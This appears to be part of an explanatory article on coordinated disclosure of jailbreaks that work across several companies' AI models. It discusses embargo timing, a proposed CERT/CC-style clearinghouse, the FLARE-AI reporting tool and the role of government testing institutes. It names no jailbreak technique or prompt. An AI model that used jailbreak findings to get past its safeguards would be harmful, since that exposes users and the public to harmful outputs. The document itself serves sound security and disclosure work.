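When several companies' models share a flaw, it is harder to decide when the embargo should end. Suppose one technique works on three companies' products, and the companies take 10, 60 and 200 days to block it. If the finder publishes everything after 90 days, attackers can use the technique on the slowest company's product for another 110 days. If the finder waits for all three, the slowest company decides when the public hears about the other two, and a company that never fixes the flaw can keep it secret forever.

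Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal avoids much of this problem. The full prompt and the harmful answers could stay secret, but the finder could tell governments and every affected company from the start, and describe the work publicly in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. On day 90 in the example, the public could learn that three companies had the flaw and one hadn't fixed it. That would still tell attackers where to look, but they would have to find the technique themselves.

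### A shared clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse, which would take reports all year, grade them by one public rubric and warn every affected company at once. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the companies support, and report how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. They base the idea on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988.

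Before the Fable 5 dispute, Longpre and Appel (2025) had called for legal protection for researchers and a shared reporting system in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which was based on a paper with 34 authors. Myers, writing for Stanford, reported that the team was talking with possible partners about a trial of a "Disclosure Coordination Center".

Part of that system now exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one form, with only six compulsory fields, into a report for every affected developer, security body and incident database. The paper estimates that without such a tool, someone might need a day or more to fill in the forms to warn a dozen organisations. FLARE-AI was still a demonstration in July, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly.

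FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC, among other organisations. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC's experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish notices about confirmed flaws, so the public might learn of a shared jailbreak from someone other than a developer.

Sending a report to twelve companies doesn't establish that all twelve have the flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another, but it may not, since FAR.AI got very different results for Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearinghouse would have to run the attack on each product before anyone could cite its records in a comparison. People who have signed bounty agreements also can't simply send it their findings, so companies would need to change the terms of those agreements.

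### Government testers

A government institute could run these tests itself. It has no model to sell, and it can get permission from the companies and keep the prompts secret. UK AISI has much of the necessary experience. Davies, who leads its work on jailbreaks, said in December 2025 that the team had spent two years working with most of the leading developers.

So far, developers have often reported an institute's findings to the public themselves, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic did for Fable 5. Outsiders could check a claim about a rival only if an institute published results for both companies' models under its own name.

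CAISI did this in 2025 when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. But CAISI might seem less neutral in a dispute like the one in June, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Fable 5. UK AISI had no part in that decision, but it relies on developers for inside access, such as it had to GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer might be less willing to grant that access if the results would appear beside a rival's.
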